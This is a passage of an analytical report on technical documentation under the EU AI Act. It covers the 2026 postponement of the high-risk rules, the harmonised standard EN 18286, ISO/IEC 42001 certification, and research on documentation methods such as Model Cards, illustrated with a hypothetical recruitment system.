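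The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The amendment removes machinery from most of the AI Act, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit, it can keep selling others of the same type and model. The recruitment company could therefore release its system on 1 December 2027 and sell that design for years without a technical file. The recitals of the 2024 Act equate a significant change with a substantial modification, so retraining that affects compliance would probably end the exemption. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities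 must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

The lawmakers cited delays in setting up the national supervisory authorities, as well as the late standards. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs without good reason. The European Commission had defended its proposal on similar grounds, citing problems that companies and others reported in consultations during 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, an article by the European transport technology partnership ERTICO, welcomes the result as "more proportionate and innovation-friendly".

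In November 2025, more than a hundred civil society organisations and trade unions signed an open letter against the wider package of digital reforms that included the proposal, calling the package a rollback of fundamental rights. The EU's data protection authorities supported simplification in their joint opinion of January 2026, but were concerned about postponing core rules while AI was developing so quickly. They also opposed the Commission's plan to end registration for systems that providers had judged not to be high-risk. The final regulation keeps this registration but requires fewer details.

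The missing standards are a good reason for some delay, but they did not make compliance impossible. Item 7 of Annex IV provides for companies that have no harmonised standard to follow. They would have had to devise their own solutions, and perhaps redo the work when the standards arrived. The delay spares them this, but it also means that for sixteen more months no provider has to show a regulator the file on a system that ranks job applicants. Employment discrimination laws still apply during that time, but an applicant or an equality body will find it harder to prove a case without the documents.

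### Simplified files and the cost of compliance

The amendment also extends a concession for smaller companies. Small and medium-sized enterprises, which have fewer than 250 employees and limited turnover or assets, may provide the elements of Annex IV in a simplified manner. Small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 employees and higher financial limits, may do the same. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission is to establish, and notified bodies must accept that form.

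Article 11 sets no deadline for the simplified form, and it is unclear whether the Commission has issued it, but the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan in item 9. A small provider that wants to be ready by December 2027 would be wise to collect the full Annex IV information now, because the simplified file must still demonstrate that the system meets the requirements, which takes the same testing.

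There is a reasonable argument for allowing small companies a simplified file, since a company with 12 employees may have nobody who can write a 400-page one. But the harm an AI system can do depends on how many people it affects, and a company that small can sell software that ranks a million applicants a year. Whether the simplified file gives an auditor enough evidence will depend on what the form leaves out. The form could shorten the description of the user interface with little loss, but it should still require the group sizes behind each test result.

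In its original 2021 proposal, the Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system priced at about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5% and 9% of the price. The proposal's supporting study estimated that a company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,400 a year to maintain it.

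These figures are forecasts that predate the final requirements. The recitals of the 2026 amendment describe the burden as "heavier than expected" but give no new figure. The forecasts do suggest that for a small company with a single product, the technical file may be the cheaper part of compliance. The amendment accordingly allows all small and medium-sized enterprises without partner or linked companies to simplify parts of their quality management system, an option the 2024 text reserved for companies with fewer than ten employees.

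## Evidence about the organisation and evidence about the system

Most of the cost that the Commission forecast for a small company comes from the quality management system, which is meant to ensure that the products meet their requirements. At the recruitment company, it might include a rule that no version goes to employers until testers have compared the shortlisting rates of women and men and the head of product has approved the result. The company would also keep records showing whether staff followed the rule for past releases.

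An auditor can learn from these documents whether the company works in a controlled way, but needs the test report with the ratio of 0.88 to learn whether version 2 treats women fairly. Some records are evidence on both questions, and they can be favourable on one and unfavourable on the other. The report on version 1, with its ratio of 0.72, counts against that version, but it counts in favour of the company because the testers ran the test and recorded a result that nobody wanted.

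The AI Act requires both kinds of evidence. Articles 8 to 15 concern the AI system, while Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system. So far, the only finished standard with legal weight under the Act is the one for Article 17.

### Presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the European Commission's request. For AI, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private standards organisations whose joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the texts. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. From that date, anyone who follows the standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who have to disprove conformity.

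Suppose the Commission had cited a standard on bias and the recruitment company followed it. A regulator who suspected that the system favoured men would have to show that it falls short of Article 10. Without such a standard, the company would have to persuade the regulator that its own methods were good enough.

The presumption determines who has to prove what but adds no evidence about the system. It applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, which the standard lists in an annex. It protects only a provider that follows the standard, and a regulator can overturn it with contrary evidence, such as a test on real applications. The standard can also lose its status. The European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a standard that does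 not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, *Artificial intelligence – Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. The Commission cited it on 14 October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard covers one article of the Act and part of another, so the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that it "changes everything" seems overstated.

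The draft that the organisations sent out for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), shows how they built it. Four of its clauses bear most directly on documentation:

- Clause 4.5 concerns documented information, the standards term for the documents and records that an organisation has to keep under control.
- Clause 8.2 has the provider determine the stages of the system's lifecycle.
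- Clause 8.4 covers verification and validation. Verification checks a product against its specification, for example whether the ratio reaches 0.80. Validation checks whether the product suits its intended use, for example whether the ranking helps a warehouse recruiter find suitable people.
- Clause 8.7 covers product documentation.

Other clauses deal with suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after release and serious incidents. The draft covers verification and validation in about a page and product documentation in less than one, which leaves little room for test methods or pass marks. An annex explains how the standard relates to others that are meant to supply technical detail.

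In the introduction to the draft, CEN-CENELEC equate quality with compliance, so a provider achieves quality by meeting all its obligations under the Act. This is narrower than the everyday meaning. A recruitment system that shortlists mediocre candidates could have quality in this sense if its accuracy were still appropriate under Article 15, while an excellent system that kept no logs would not. The definition connects the organisation to the system, since a provider whose product breaches Article 10 has not achieved quality, however good its procedures are. But it does not create a presumption of conformity, because it is in the introduction.

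The presumption depends on Annex ZA of EN 18286, which matches the standard's clauses to the law. The annex covers Article 17(1), which lists what a quality management system must contain, and the first sentence of Article 11(1), which requires an up-to-date technical file before release. It omits the next sentence, which requires the file to demonstrate that the system meets the requirements. A company that follows the standard is therefore presumed to have an up-to-date file, but the file is not presumed to demonstrate compliance. The company must also use other means to prove compliance on risk management, data, logging, instructions, human oversight and accuracy.

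The Commission's criteria for harmonised standards favour evidence about products. According to its reply to the Ombudsman, the checklist for reviewing these standards says that requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The draft of EN 18286 has a clause on each of the latter, which would have been hard to avoid because Article 17 regulates the provider. As a result, a regulator can learn little about any particular system from the one harmonised standard available.

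### The standards still to come

The Commission requested standards on ten subjects. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline of April 2025 and the extended deadline of August 2025, and in late October 2026 the European Parliament still listed every standard except EN 18286 as in development. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out in May for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and the public can comment. Slovenia's standards body issued its editions of two other drafts on 1 July, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on logging and *prEN 18282* (2026) on cybersecurity. The other titles in the table come from Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet by Luxembourg's standards body.

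| Subject | Article | Document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Enquiry draft, May 2026 |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 | In development |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Open for comment, October 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | National edition of the draft, July 2026 |
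| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | In development |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | In development |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision | In development |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate title on Luxembourg's list of major drafts | In development |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | National edition of the draft, July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 | In development |

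A draft normally goes from the enquiry to a formal vote by the national members, and then to the Commission for review. To save time, CEN and CENELEC now let an AI draft skip the vote if the enquiry goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this procedure "exceptional and temporary". The procedure leaves comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard, so a mistake that a reader spots may still be published, although the Commission could refuse to cite the standard.

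The recruitment company would benefit most from the standard on bias. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, expects the standard's interpretation of fairness to shape what compliance means in practice, and warns that limited transparency and oversight leave companies considerable power. The benefit depends largely on whether the final text sets a measure and a minimum. If it leaves both to the provider, a company that chose 0.70 might get the same presumption as one that chose 0.80. The Commission's checklist should prevent this, since it requires reproducible tests and wording that rules out arbitrary choices. But a single minimum for every kind of hiring would be hard to justify, so the drafters may well leave some of the choice to providers.

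### Criticism of how the standards are made

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the drafting process. It argued that the drafting should be open to the public because the EU's Court of Justice had ruled in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law. It also argued that a few large companies dominated the process. The group wanted the committee to publish its minutes and its experts' affiliations, and it wanted consultants to name their clients.

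The European Commission replied that companies are the main users of the standards and have technical knowledge that the drafters need. It warned that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude AI providers altogether. It also cited a survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The survey offers limited reassurance, because "independents" might include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount does not show who wrote the text. The Commission could not resolve these doubts from its own files, because the committee's online platform identifies only the national body that appointed each expert.

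The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the 25 November decision that closed the case, found no maladministration. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. She still urged the Commission to press the standards organisations for more transparency.

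The criticism affects how much the presumption is worth, because outsiders cannot read the minutes that might explain why the drafters considered a given test sufficient, even though a provider must document the reasons for its own design choices. Outsiders have a better claim to the finished texts, since the Commission accepts, after a 2024 court ruling, that it must disclose the harmonised standards it has cited, which now include EN 18286.

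### ISO/IEC 42001 and how certification works

Many companies started with an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system*. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, well before EN 18286. Any organisation that develops or uses AI can adopt it. The organisation sets objectives, assesses its risks and the effects of its systems on people, and chooses from an annex of 38 controls, which include testing, data management and technical documentation. The organisation must justify any control it leaves out.

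The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 because its purpose and its concept of risk differ from the Act's. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, and that effect can be positive. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Losing its largest customer would be a serious risk for the recruitment company under the ISO definition, whereas the Act requires the company to consider the risk that qualified women lose the chance of an interview. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives no presumption of conformity, although a company that holds one has probably done some of the work already. The draft of EN 18286 includes an annex that matches the clauses of the two standards.

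An organisation that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which audits it in two stages:

1. The auditors read the documents, such as the policy, the risk assessment method, the list of chosen controls and the reports of internal audits. They judge whether the organisation is ready for the next stage.
2. The auditors check practice. They interview staff, watch people work and follow a sample of records to see whether the organisation does what its documents describe.

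A document can pass the first stage even if nobody does the work it describes, so most of the certificate's value comes from the second stage. At the recruitment company, the auditors might read in the first stage that testers compare shortlisting rates before every release. In the second stage, they might pick three of the past year's twelve releases and ask for the test reports and signatures. If they pick at random, each release has a 25% chance of being checked.

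People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to grant the certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the auditors return at least once a year for a shorter visit. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which also forbids certifiers to consult on the systems they certify. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds rules for AI, including what auditors must know about it and how much time they must allow. An auditor who did not understand machine learning might accept any signed test report without asking how the testers chose the applicants.

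### A certified provider and the ratio of 0.72

A certificate would not necessarily stop the recruitment company from releasing its first version. Suppose its procedure allows the head of product to approve a version below 0.80 for up to three months, with written reasons and a plan for improvement. In March, the testers report the ratio of 0.72 while a large customer is waiting. The head of product follows the procedure and approves the release, noting that the company will retrain the model in June.

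An auditor of this release will find a test report, a signed exception and a plan. A good auditor might ask whether such exceptions fit the company's objective of fair recruitment, but the records would match the procedure. Meanwhile, if 10,000 women apply through the system in those three months, 1,800 of them reach a shortlist. At the company's minimum, with the men's rate still at 25%, 2,000 would.

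If the procedure allowed no exceptions and the head of product released the version anyway, the auditor could record a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The company would then have to correct the cause, and could keep its certificate if it did so convincingly. But the auditor might never look at that release, or the release might happen a week after the auditor leaves.

The auditors may still have done their job well, because they certify the management system, not the AI system. ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits a certified company from putting the certification mark on a product in a way that suggests the product itself conforms. EN 18286 would not protect the company either, since a regulator could still test the system against Articles 10 and 15.

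### How much process evidence is worth

Defenders of process evidence argue that good products usually come from good processes. A company that has to test before each release will find faults that a less careful company would miss, and one that investigates complaints will learn from them. Its records also become more reliable. In the earlier example, an auditor gave each of four premises behind a test report a 90% probability, so the probability that the auditor could rely on the report was 66%. If effective controls raise three of those premises to 98% (that somebody did the work, recorded it truthfully and tested the right version), the overall probability rises to 0.98³ × 0.9, or about 85%. The fourth premise is that the test result bears on the requirement, and controls over record-keeping do little to make that more likely.

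Critics object that a certificate covers only procedure. The company chooses many of its own objectives, and it can follow a poor procedure perfectly. It also chooses and pays the certifier. If companies with bad systems can get the certificate almost as easily as companies with good ones, the certificate's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and an auditor should learn little from it. There is little evidence yet for estimating that ratio for AI, since the rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers date only from 2025.

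Direct evidence about a system can be decisive even if nobody outside the company has seen its procedures. In 2025, equality bodies in the Netherlands and France found that Facebook's algorithm delivered job advertisements in a discriminatory way. As Napolitano recounts, both decisions followed an investigation by the campaign group Global Witness that revealed a striking gender gap in who saw the advertisements. A certificate for the company's management system would have been weak evidence against that finding, because it would have covered the company's procedures rather than the algorithm's results.

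The best reply to the critics is that a test covers one version, whereas a process also covers future versions. Suppose the recruitment company changes its model every month, and each new version has a 20% chance of falling below 0.80, independently of the others. Even an excellent test report on the January version is no evidence about the other eleven. If the company releases all twelve versions, the probability that at least one falls below 0.80 is 1 − 0.8¹², or about 93%.

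Now suppose the company tests every candidate version before release, and the check stops 90% of the failing ones and none of the good ones. Of 100 candidates, 80 good ones and 2 failing ones get through, so about 2.4% of released versions fail. Over twelve releases, the probability of at least one failure drops to about 26%. Good evidence that the check works is therefore very useful to an employer who signs a contract for the whole year. But a 26% chance of a failing version is high for a system that decides who gets an interview, so the employer also needs a test of each version.

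The benefit depends on whether the check stops bad versions, and a written procedure with signatures doesn't show that it does. An auditor can ask for the last version that the company refused to release. If the company has checked twelve versions and never rejected one, all twelve may have been good, but with a 20% failure rate the chance of that is only about 7%. It's more likely that the check doesn't work. A file with the report on version 1, its ratio of 0.72 and a signed decision not to release it would be much better evidence that the process works.

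## Documentation methods, and why developers have no shared one

The AI Act prescribes no layout for the technical file, so the recruitment company has to decide how to describe its system, at what length and for how expert a reader. Researchers and companies have published dozens of documentation methods that could help, most of them before the Act became law in 2024. A few are well known, but none has become the usual way to write a technical file.

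### Methods for informing users

A datasheet is a questionnaire about a dataset. Timnit Gebru and colleagues devised it to help people judge whether a dataset suits their purpose. It asks why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses it suits, and who distributes and maintains it. The intended readers include policymakers, journalists and the people whose data the dataset contains, according to *Guidelines for Documentation of AI-enabled Systems* (2025), a technical report from the European standards organisation ETSI. The recruitment company could use a datasheet to describe its 80,000 applications, but would need another document for the model.

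Researchers at Google proposed Model Cards in 2019 as information sheets about trained models, with sections on a model's intended use, its performance and the conditions under which performance varies. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, adopted the format. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025), Model Cards are now the main way developers inform the people who build on their models.

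A Model Card describes a model, but the company's requirement applies to the whole system. The ratio between women and men depends on the length of the shortlist as well as on the ranking model, so an accurate card for the model could leave out the figure the company most needs to prove.

FactSheets, which IBM researchers published in 2019, cover more than datasheets or Model Cards do. They describe a whole AI service, which may combine many models trained on many datasets, from development through testing and deployment to maintenance. The idea comes from the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer vouches for its own product. A FactSheet is therefore closer to a technical file, but suppliers write it voluntarily, mainly to give customers reasons to trust the service.

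These methods were designed to help people choose and use data, models and services, and a summary is often enough for that. A developer who finds a thin Model Card can pick another model, but an auditor has to reach a conclusion about a particular system and needs the evidence behind the summary. If a card gives an accuracy of 91%, the auditor will want the test log and the signed report that Annex IV requires.

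Voluntary publication also affects which systems get documented. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?* (2024), Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society in 2023 and gave them completed documents to read, such as Model Cards and datasheets. Some participants worried that companies would publish such documents for models that reflect well on them and not for the riskiest ones. Kawakami and colleagues also point out that developers' needs shaped most of these documents, although lawmakers are now turning them into compliance tools.

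### Methods for the AI Act

Isabelle Hupont and colleagues designed Use Case Cards with the Act in mind. A card describes what a system is for and who is involved, so that a reader can work out its risk category. A card for the recruitment system would show that ranking applicants is a listed use. It wouldn't show whether the system ranks them well, because the method leaves out technical information and the details of risk management, as Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues acknowledge in *AI Cards* (2024).

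An AI Card summarises a whole system for one intended use. Its nine sections cover general information, the intended use, the main components, data processing, human involvement, risks, quality, planned changes, and the regulations and standards the system follows. The section on human involvement, for example, records whether applicants know that an AI system is assessing them and whether they can challenge or correct its output. The card links to separate documents on the data and models. It leaves out confidential details so people outside the company can read it, and it has a machine-readable version.

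Golpayegani and colleagues tried AI Cards with 23 students of data protection and AI law, some of whom held senior posts in public bodies, companies or campaign groups. The students gave the method an average usability score of 66 out of 100, and four doubted that it would be useful for communicating with the public. Participants also suggested adding the system's limitations and the dates of its tests. An auditor would want the dates too, because without them it is hard to tell which version of the system was tested.

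*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) provides free templates for the full technical file. There is one each for data, models and applications, so that each team documents its own work and refers to the other teams' documents instead of copying them. Nobody changes a finished version of a document, so a later reader can see what the company knew about the system at the time.

One of the completed examples describes a model that extracts customers' silhouettes from photographs for a system that recommends clothing sizes. The document reports that the model works well regardless of gender and skin tone, but that its performance differs measurably between body shapes. The errors are smaller than those a trained person typically makes when measuring a body. But they could grow as other parts of the system process the silhouettes, so a developer who reads the document has good reason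 to test the whole system on different body shapes. The recruitment company needs the same kind of warning from the supplier of its language model.

ETSI's report offers a procedure for planning documentation. The developer decides what to document, who will read it, which events call for an update, what format suits the reader and how much detail the risk justifies. At the recruitment company, the June retraining would call for an update. The report also has guidance on the individual requirements of the Act, and sample entries for a healthcare system and for a system that detects people near construction machinery.

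### How much of Annex IV the methods cover

ETSI also compared twelve existing methods with 29 elements of information that the Act requires, and marked an element as covered if the method addressed it at least partly. The table below sorts 28 of these elements under the main headings of Annex IV; the other, privacy, doesn't fit any single heading. The figures in the first three columns come from ETSI's comparison, and the other entries are based on the developers' descriptions of their methods. The table omits items 7 and 8 of the annex because a provider can mostly answer them with a list of standards and a copy of its declaration.

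| Annex IV heading | Datasheets | Model Cards | FactSheets | Use Case Cards | AI Cards | TechOps | ETSI procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description (1) | 0 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 7 | Intended use | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Design and development (2(a)–(c)) | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | No | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Data (2(d)) | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 7 of 7 | No | Summary and links | Yes | Guidance |
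| Testing and metrics (2(g), 4) | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | No | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Cybersecurity (2(h)) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | No | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Human oversight and control (2(e), 3) | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Risk management (5) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | No | Summary | Yes | Guidance |
| Changes (2(f), 6) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | No | Planned changes | Yes | Guidance |
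| Monitoring after release (9) | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | No | No | Yes | Guidance |

When privacy is included, datasheets cover 8 of the 29 elements, Model Cards cover 14 and FactSheets cover 24. Golpayegani and colleagues describe an earlier comparison of six methods in which FactSheets also came first. None of ETSI's twelve methods covers cybersecurity, the hardware, the user interface or how the system interacts with other products.

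The scores are generous, since a method can get full marks for a heading that it covers in one line. Datasheets even get a mark for risk management, although they concern only a dataset. The scores also depend on who assigns them. ETSI credits FactSheets with covering how developers collected their data, whereas Puhlfürß and colleagues found nothing in FactSheets or Model Cards that requires developers to explain where, how and when they obtained it. Puhlfürß and colleagues did find security covered in both FactSheets and Model Cards, but ETSI found it in neither. A difference of one or two elements in the table therefore means little. Larger gaps are more reliable, such as the finding that datasheets cover almost nothing except data.

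Similarly, a "Yes" entry for TechOps means only that the template has a place for the information. A developer can still leave that place empty or fill it with an unsupported claim.

### What reviews of the methods found

Königstorfer reached a similar conclusion about coverage in his 2024 review. He searched 22 journals and conferences, and then Google Scholar, for work published between 2011 and 2023. From 555 search results and the references in the most relevant papers, he selected 38 papers that contained a concrete method. Most of the methods covered one topic, such as the training data, or one field, such as medical trials. A developer might have to combine several to document a single requirement, and it was unclear how to combine them to satisfy an auditor.

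He also found that no auditor or governance expert had evaluated any of the methods. None of the guidelines explained how to document a model that developers retrain often, as the recruitment company does every June. The review leaves out unpublished methods that companies use internally, and it draws mainly on medicine and information systems, so it may have missed better methods.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, examined 37 documentation methods and 22 studies of how documentation works in practice. Most of the methods had undergone little testing. For 26 of them, the only evaluation was a completed example showing that the documentation could be produced. Four had no evaluation, and researchers had studied only one, Google's Data Cards, with practitioners in their normal workplace. Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for their relevance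 instead of searching systematically, so these numbers describe only the methods they selected.

The 22 studies provide mixed evidence that documentation helps. In one, people who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to notice ethical problems without prompting. But people without it often noticed the same problems when asked, and both groups struggled to work out what to do about them. In another, many non-technical staff could not identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. Winecoff and Bogen conclude that there is little direct evidence that documentation improves the governance of AI systems. The evidence is also indirect for an auditor, who needs to know whether documents distinguish good systems from bad ones, because most of these studies tested whether documents help colleagues and users.

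Even a good form is of little use if developers don't complete it. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues published a study of more than 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. Fewer than 30% of the cards contained evaluation results, according to Winecoff and Bogen, who cite the study. Many also lacked details on limitations and unsuitable uses. The study covers the site as it was then and includes hobby projects whose developers had no duty to document anything, so it may underestimate what a company would write for a regulator.

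Puhlfürß and colleagues looked at far fewer cards but in more depth. They first drew up a list of 43 ethical requirements for documentation, using 26 guidelines on AI ethics, three documentation methods, three earlier studies of model cards and ten actual cards. They then checked which of the requirements each source covered:

| Source | Requirements covered, of 43 |
|---|---|
| European Commission's assessment list for trustworthy AI | 34 |
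| FactSheets | 24 |
| Model Cards, as a format | 20 |
| Five cards that earlier studies had praised, taken together | 13 |
| Five cards for popular models, taken together | 11 |

All ten cards had information on the quality of the data, the training or the results. None described a technique for detecting bias or explained how the model arrives at its predictions, and only one reported on an audit. Ten cards are a small sample, but half came from a group that other researchers had singled out as good, so the average card is probably worse.

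The 43 requirements go beyond the law. A provider could leave out a model's carbon footprint, for example, and still have a complete file under Annex IV. The missing information on bias is more serious. If the recruitment company had only a typical model card from its supplier, it would not know whether the language model extracts facts equally well from women's and men's CVs, and would have to test this itself.

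### What developers say

Königstorfer and Thalmann (2022), in *AI Documentation*, interviewed people who work with AI in regulated settings, where software must be certified or validated before release. They found that conventional software documentation did not give auditors enough evidence, that guidelines for AI were not yet available, and that this discouraged companies from adopting AI in such settings. The extent of the documentation depended on the risk of the use. Their 2021 study had already found that industry experts were unsure how to meet the requirements for documenting AI.

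More detailed guidance has appeared since then, but a recent study suggests that the difficulty persists. For *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*, Wang and Groth (2026) interviewed 14 people in the EU between April and December 2025. Ten worked with data or models in fields such as banking, health and transport, and four did legal and compliance work at audit firms. The interviewers described hypothetical situations, including an approaching audit, and asked the participants what their teams would realistically do.

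Many participants said they could produce some evidence, such as accuracy checks, examples of bias tests and a basic record of where the data came from. But they had no continuous account of the process from data collection to model release. One engineer could show only "what we tested last month". A data scientist at a bank joked that reconstructing the full history of a dataset would mean chasing five teams and seven tools.

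Interviews with fourteen people, mostly from large companies and recruited through professional contacts, cannot show how common the problem is. The participants also described their work from memory, and the interviewers could not check their accounts against files. But participants had little reason to exaggerate their own failings. The sample also leaned towards people with compliance experience, so developers elsewhere may well have even less documentation.

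If the recruitment company were in this position, it could give an auditor the test report on version 2, but it could not explain why the developers left some applications out of the training data or show that version 2 was the version they had tested. Two of the four premises behind the report would then depend on people's memories.

### Why the records are missing

Some developers don't know what to write. Lucaj and colleagues asked 15 people to comment on the TechOps templates and found that the 13 without a legal background were largely unaware of what the Act requires. Some did not see why anyone would want to know a model's hyperparameters, the settings developers choose before training. It may also be unclear whose job the documentation is. At one organisation in Wang and Groth's study, the data team thought the legal team was reviewing certain procedures, while the legal team thought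 the data team was in control of them.

Others know what to write but lack the time. One participant from the financial industry spent weeks every year on a 200-page report that explained the team's technical work in plain language. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed studies in which developers under time pressure left questions unanswered or copied text from another system's documentation. Copying is worse for an auditor, who will notice a blank field but could mistake a copied description of the wrong dataset for evidence.

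The person who writes documentation often gets little benefit from it. Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, conducted 24 interviews with practitioners at large technology companies, smaller AI firms and consultancies in eleven countries. Some engineers said that documentation did not count towards their promotion, and one founder called it a "luxury". Suppose a developer spends six hours documenting a dataset, and the record later saves five colleagues two hours each. The company gains four hours overall, but if managers reward only new features, the developer has good reason to skip the record.

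Chang and Custis's interviewees mostly had no legal duty to document, and they reported that organisations gave documentation low priority when no regulation or customer demanded it. The AI Act will change this incentive for high-risk systems, but organisations required to produce a file may simply do the work in the weeks before an inspection. Participants in Wang and Groth's study already described compliance work that began when an audit approached or something went wrong.

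By then, some of the history is gone because developers have forgotten why they chose a setting or have left the company. The usual software for tracking models and data can record that a new version uses an extra data source, but not why the team added it or whether the law allowed this. At the recruitment company, a developer who is asked two years later why version 1 excluded certain applications can only guess. The developer can still fill in a form's field for reasons, but the answer won't be a record made at the time.

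Secrecy is a further obstacle. Organisations told Chang and Custis that they hesitated to reveal how their models work because competitors might benefit. Some TechOps users shared this worry, and Lucaj and colleagues advise them to describe a model's type and architecture but leave out the methods for fine-tuning and optimising it. This is sensible for a document that customers will see. But the technical file goes to authorities and notified bodies and must explain the main design choices, so the same omissions could leave it incomplete. A provider can solve this by keeping a full file for the authorities and publishing a summary such as an AI Card. If its supplier withholds the information, the provider can only insist on access in the contract or choose another supplier.

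A shared form would help most with missing guidance. It could also save some time, since developers would not have to invent a structure for every product. But it would do little to change promotion criteria, and it would not recover reasons that nobody wrote down.

### The Graz guideline

Shortly after Königstorfer's review appeared, his group at the University of Graz published a guideline that addresses some of the gaps (Koenigstorfer, Krieger and Thalmann, 2024, *Bridging AI Development and Compliance*). It is designed for organisations that have to satisfy auditors, and it covers how developers built the AI system and how the organisation fits the system into its business and governs it. The group evaluated the guideline in two use cases with seven expert practitioners, and an AI auditor validated the result.

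The guideline rests on four design principles. In the recruitment example, they might work as follows:

- Documentation should adapt to its context. The company describes its shortlists in detail, because they decide who gets an interview, and spends less effort on the colours of the user interface.
- Developers should reuse existing evidence. If the training program already logs the settings of each run, nobody has to type them into a separate form.
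- The process of documenting should be clear. The testers know that they have to file a report before the head of product approves a version, and who checks that they have done so.
- Documents should link to evidence from the system. Next to the ratio of 0.88, the file gives the location of the test log and the hash of the model.

The first three principles respond to developers' complaints, such as irrelevant questions, lack of time and unclear responsibility. The link to system evidence matters most to an auditor, who can use it to check that the test was run, and on the right version. It also makes a false statement harder to keep up, because the writer would have to falsify the log too.

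Königstorfer found no auditor approval for the methods in his review, so one auditor's approval is an improvement, but other auditors might have stricter standards. A more demanding test would be to give several auditors files on systems with known faults, with only some of the files following the guideline, and count the faults they find. If the guideline works, the auditors should find more of the faults in the files that follow it.

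### Attempts at a common format

The harmonised standards will probably not provide a shared official format for the Act. Golpayegani and colleagues noted in 2024 that the Commission's draft request did not ask for a standard on documenting data, models or AI systems. None of the standards now in development is about the layout of the technical file, and EN 18286 does not prescribe a layout.

In its technical report, ETSI argues for a single documentation scheme that would cover everything the Act requires. It says that existing methods are fragmented and that documentation of updates and performance after release is often missing, which makes it difficult for authorities to inspect products. Because it is a technical report, it contains only recommendations, and following them creates no presumption of conformity. ETSI also recommends tailoring documents to their readers, so files would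 still differ under the single scheme.

Work outside the EU may help with the content of documentation. In 2025, NIST published an outline for a standard on documenting datasets and models, as part of a project in which it writes early texts, called zero drafts, for standards bodies to develop. The international standard ISO/IEC 12792 sets out a taxonomy of the information that people may need about an AI system. A taxonomy gives companies common names for what they disclose, which is useful if a provider and its supplier would otherwise use different words for the same thing, but it does not specify how much evidence to attach.

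The Commission's simplified form for smaller companies could have more influence than any of these, because a small provider that uses it will not have to justify its choice of layout. Larger companies cannot rely on the form, but they may well copy its headings, because regulators will be used to them. Anything carelessly left out of the form could therefore also be missing from larger companies' documentation.

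### One format or several

A common format makes files easier to compare. Suppose a regulator collects the files of 40 companies that sell recruitment systems. If each reports shortlisting rates in the same field, along with the number of applicants, an official can list the ratios in an afternoon and look first at the lowest ones. With 40 different layouts, somebody has to read every file to find the figures. An empty field is also easier to notice than the absence of a paragraph that the provider was never required to write.

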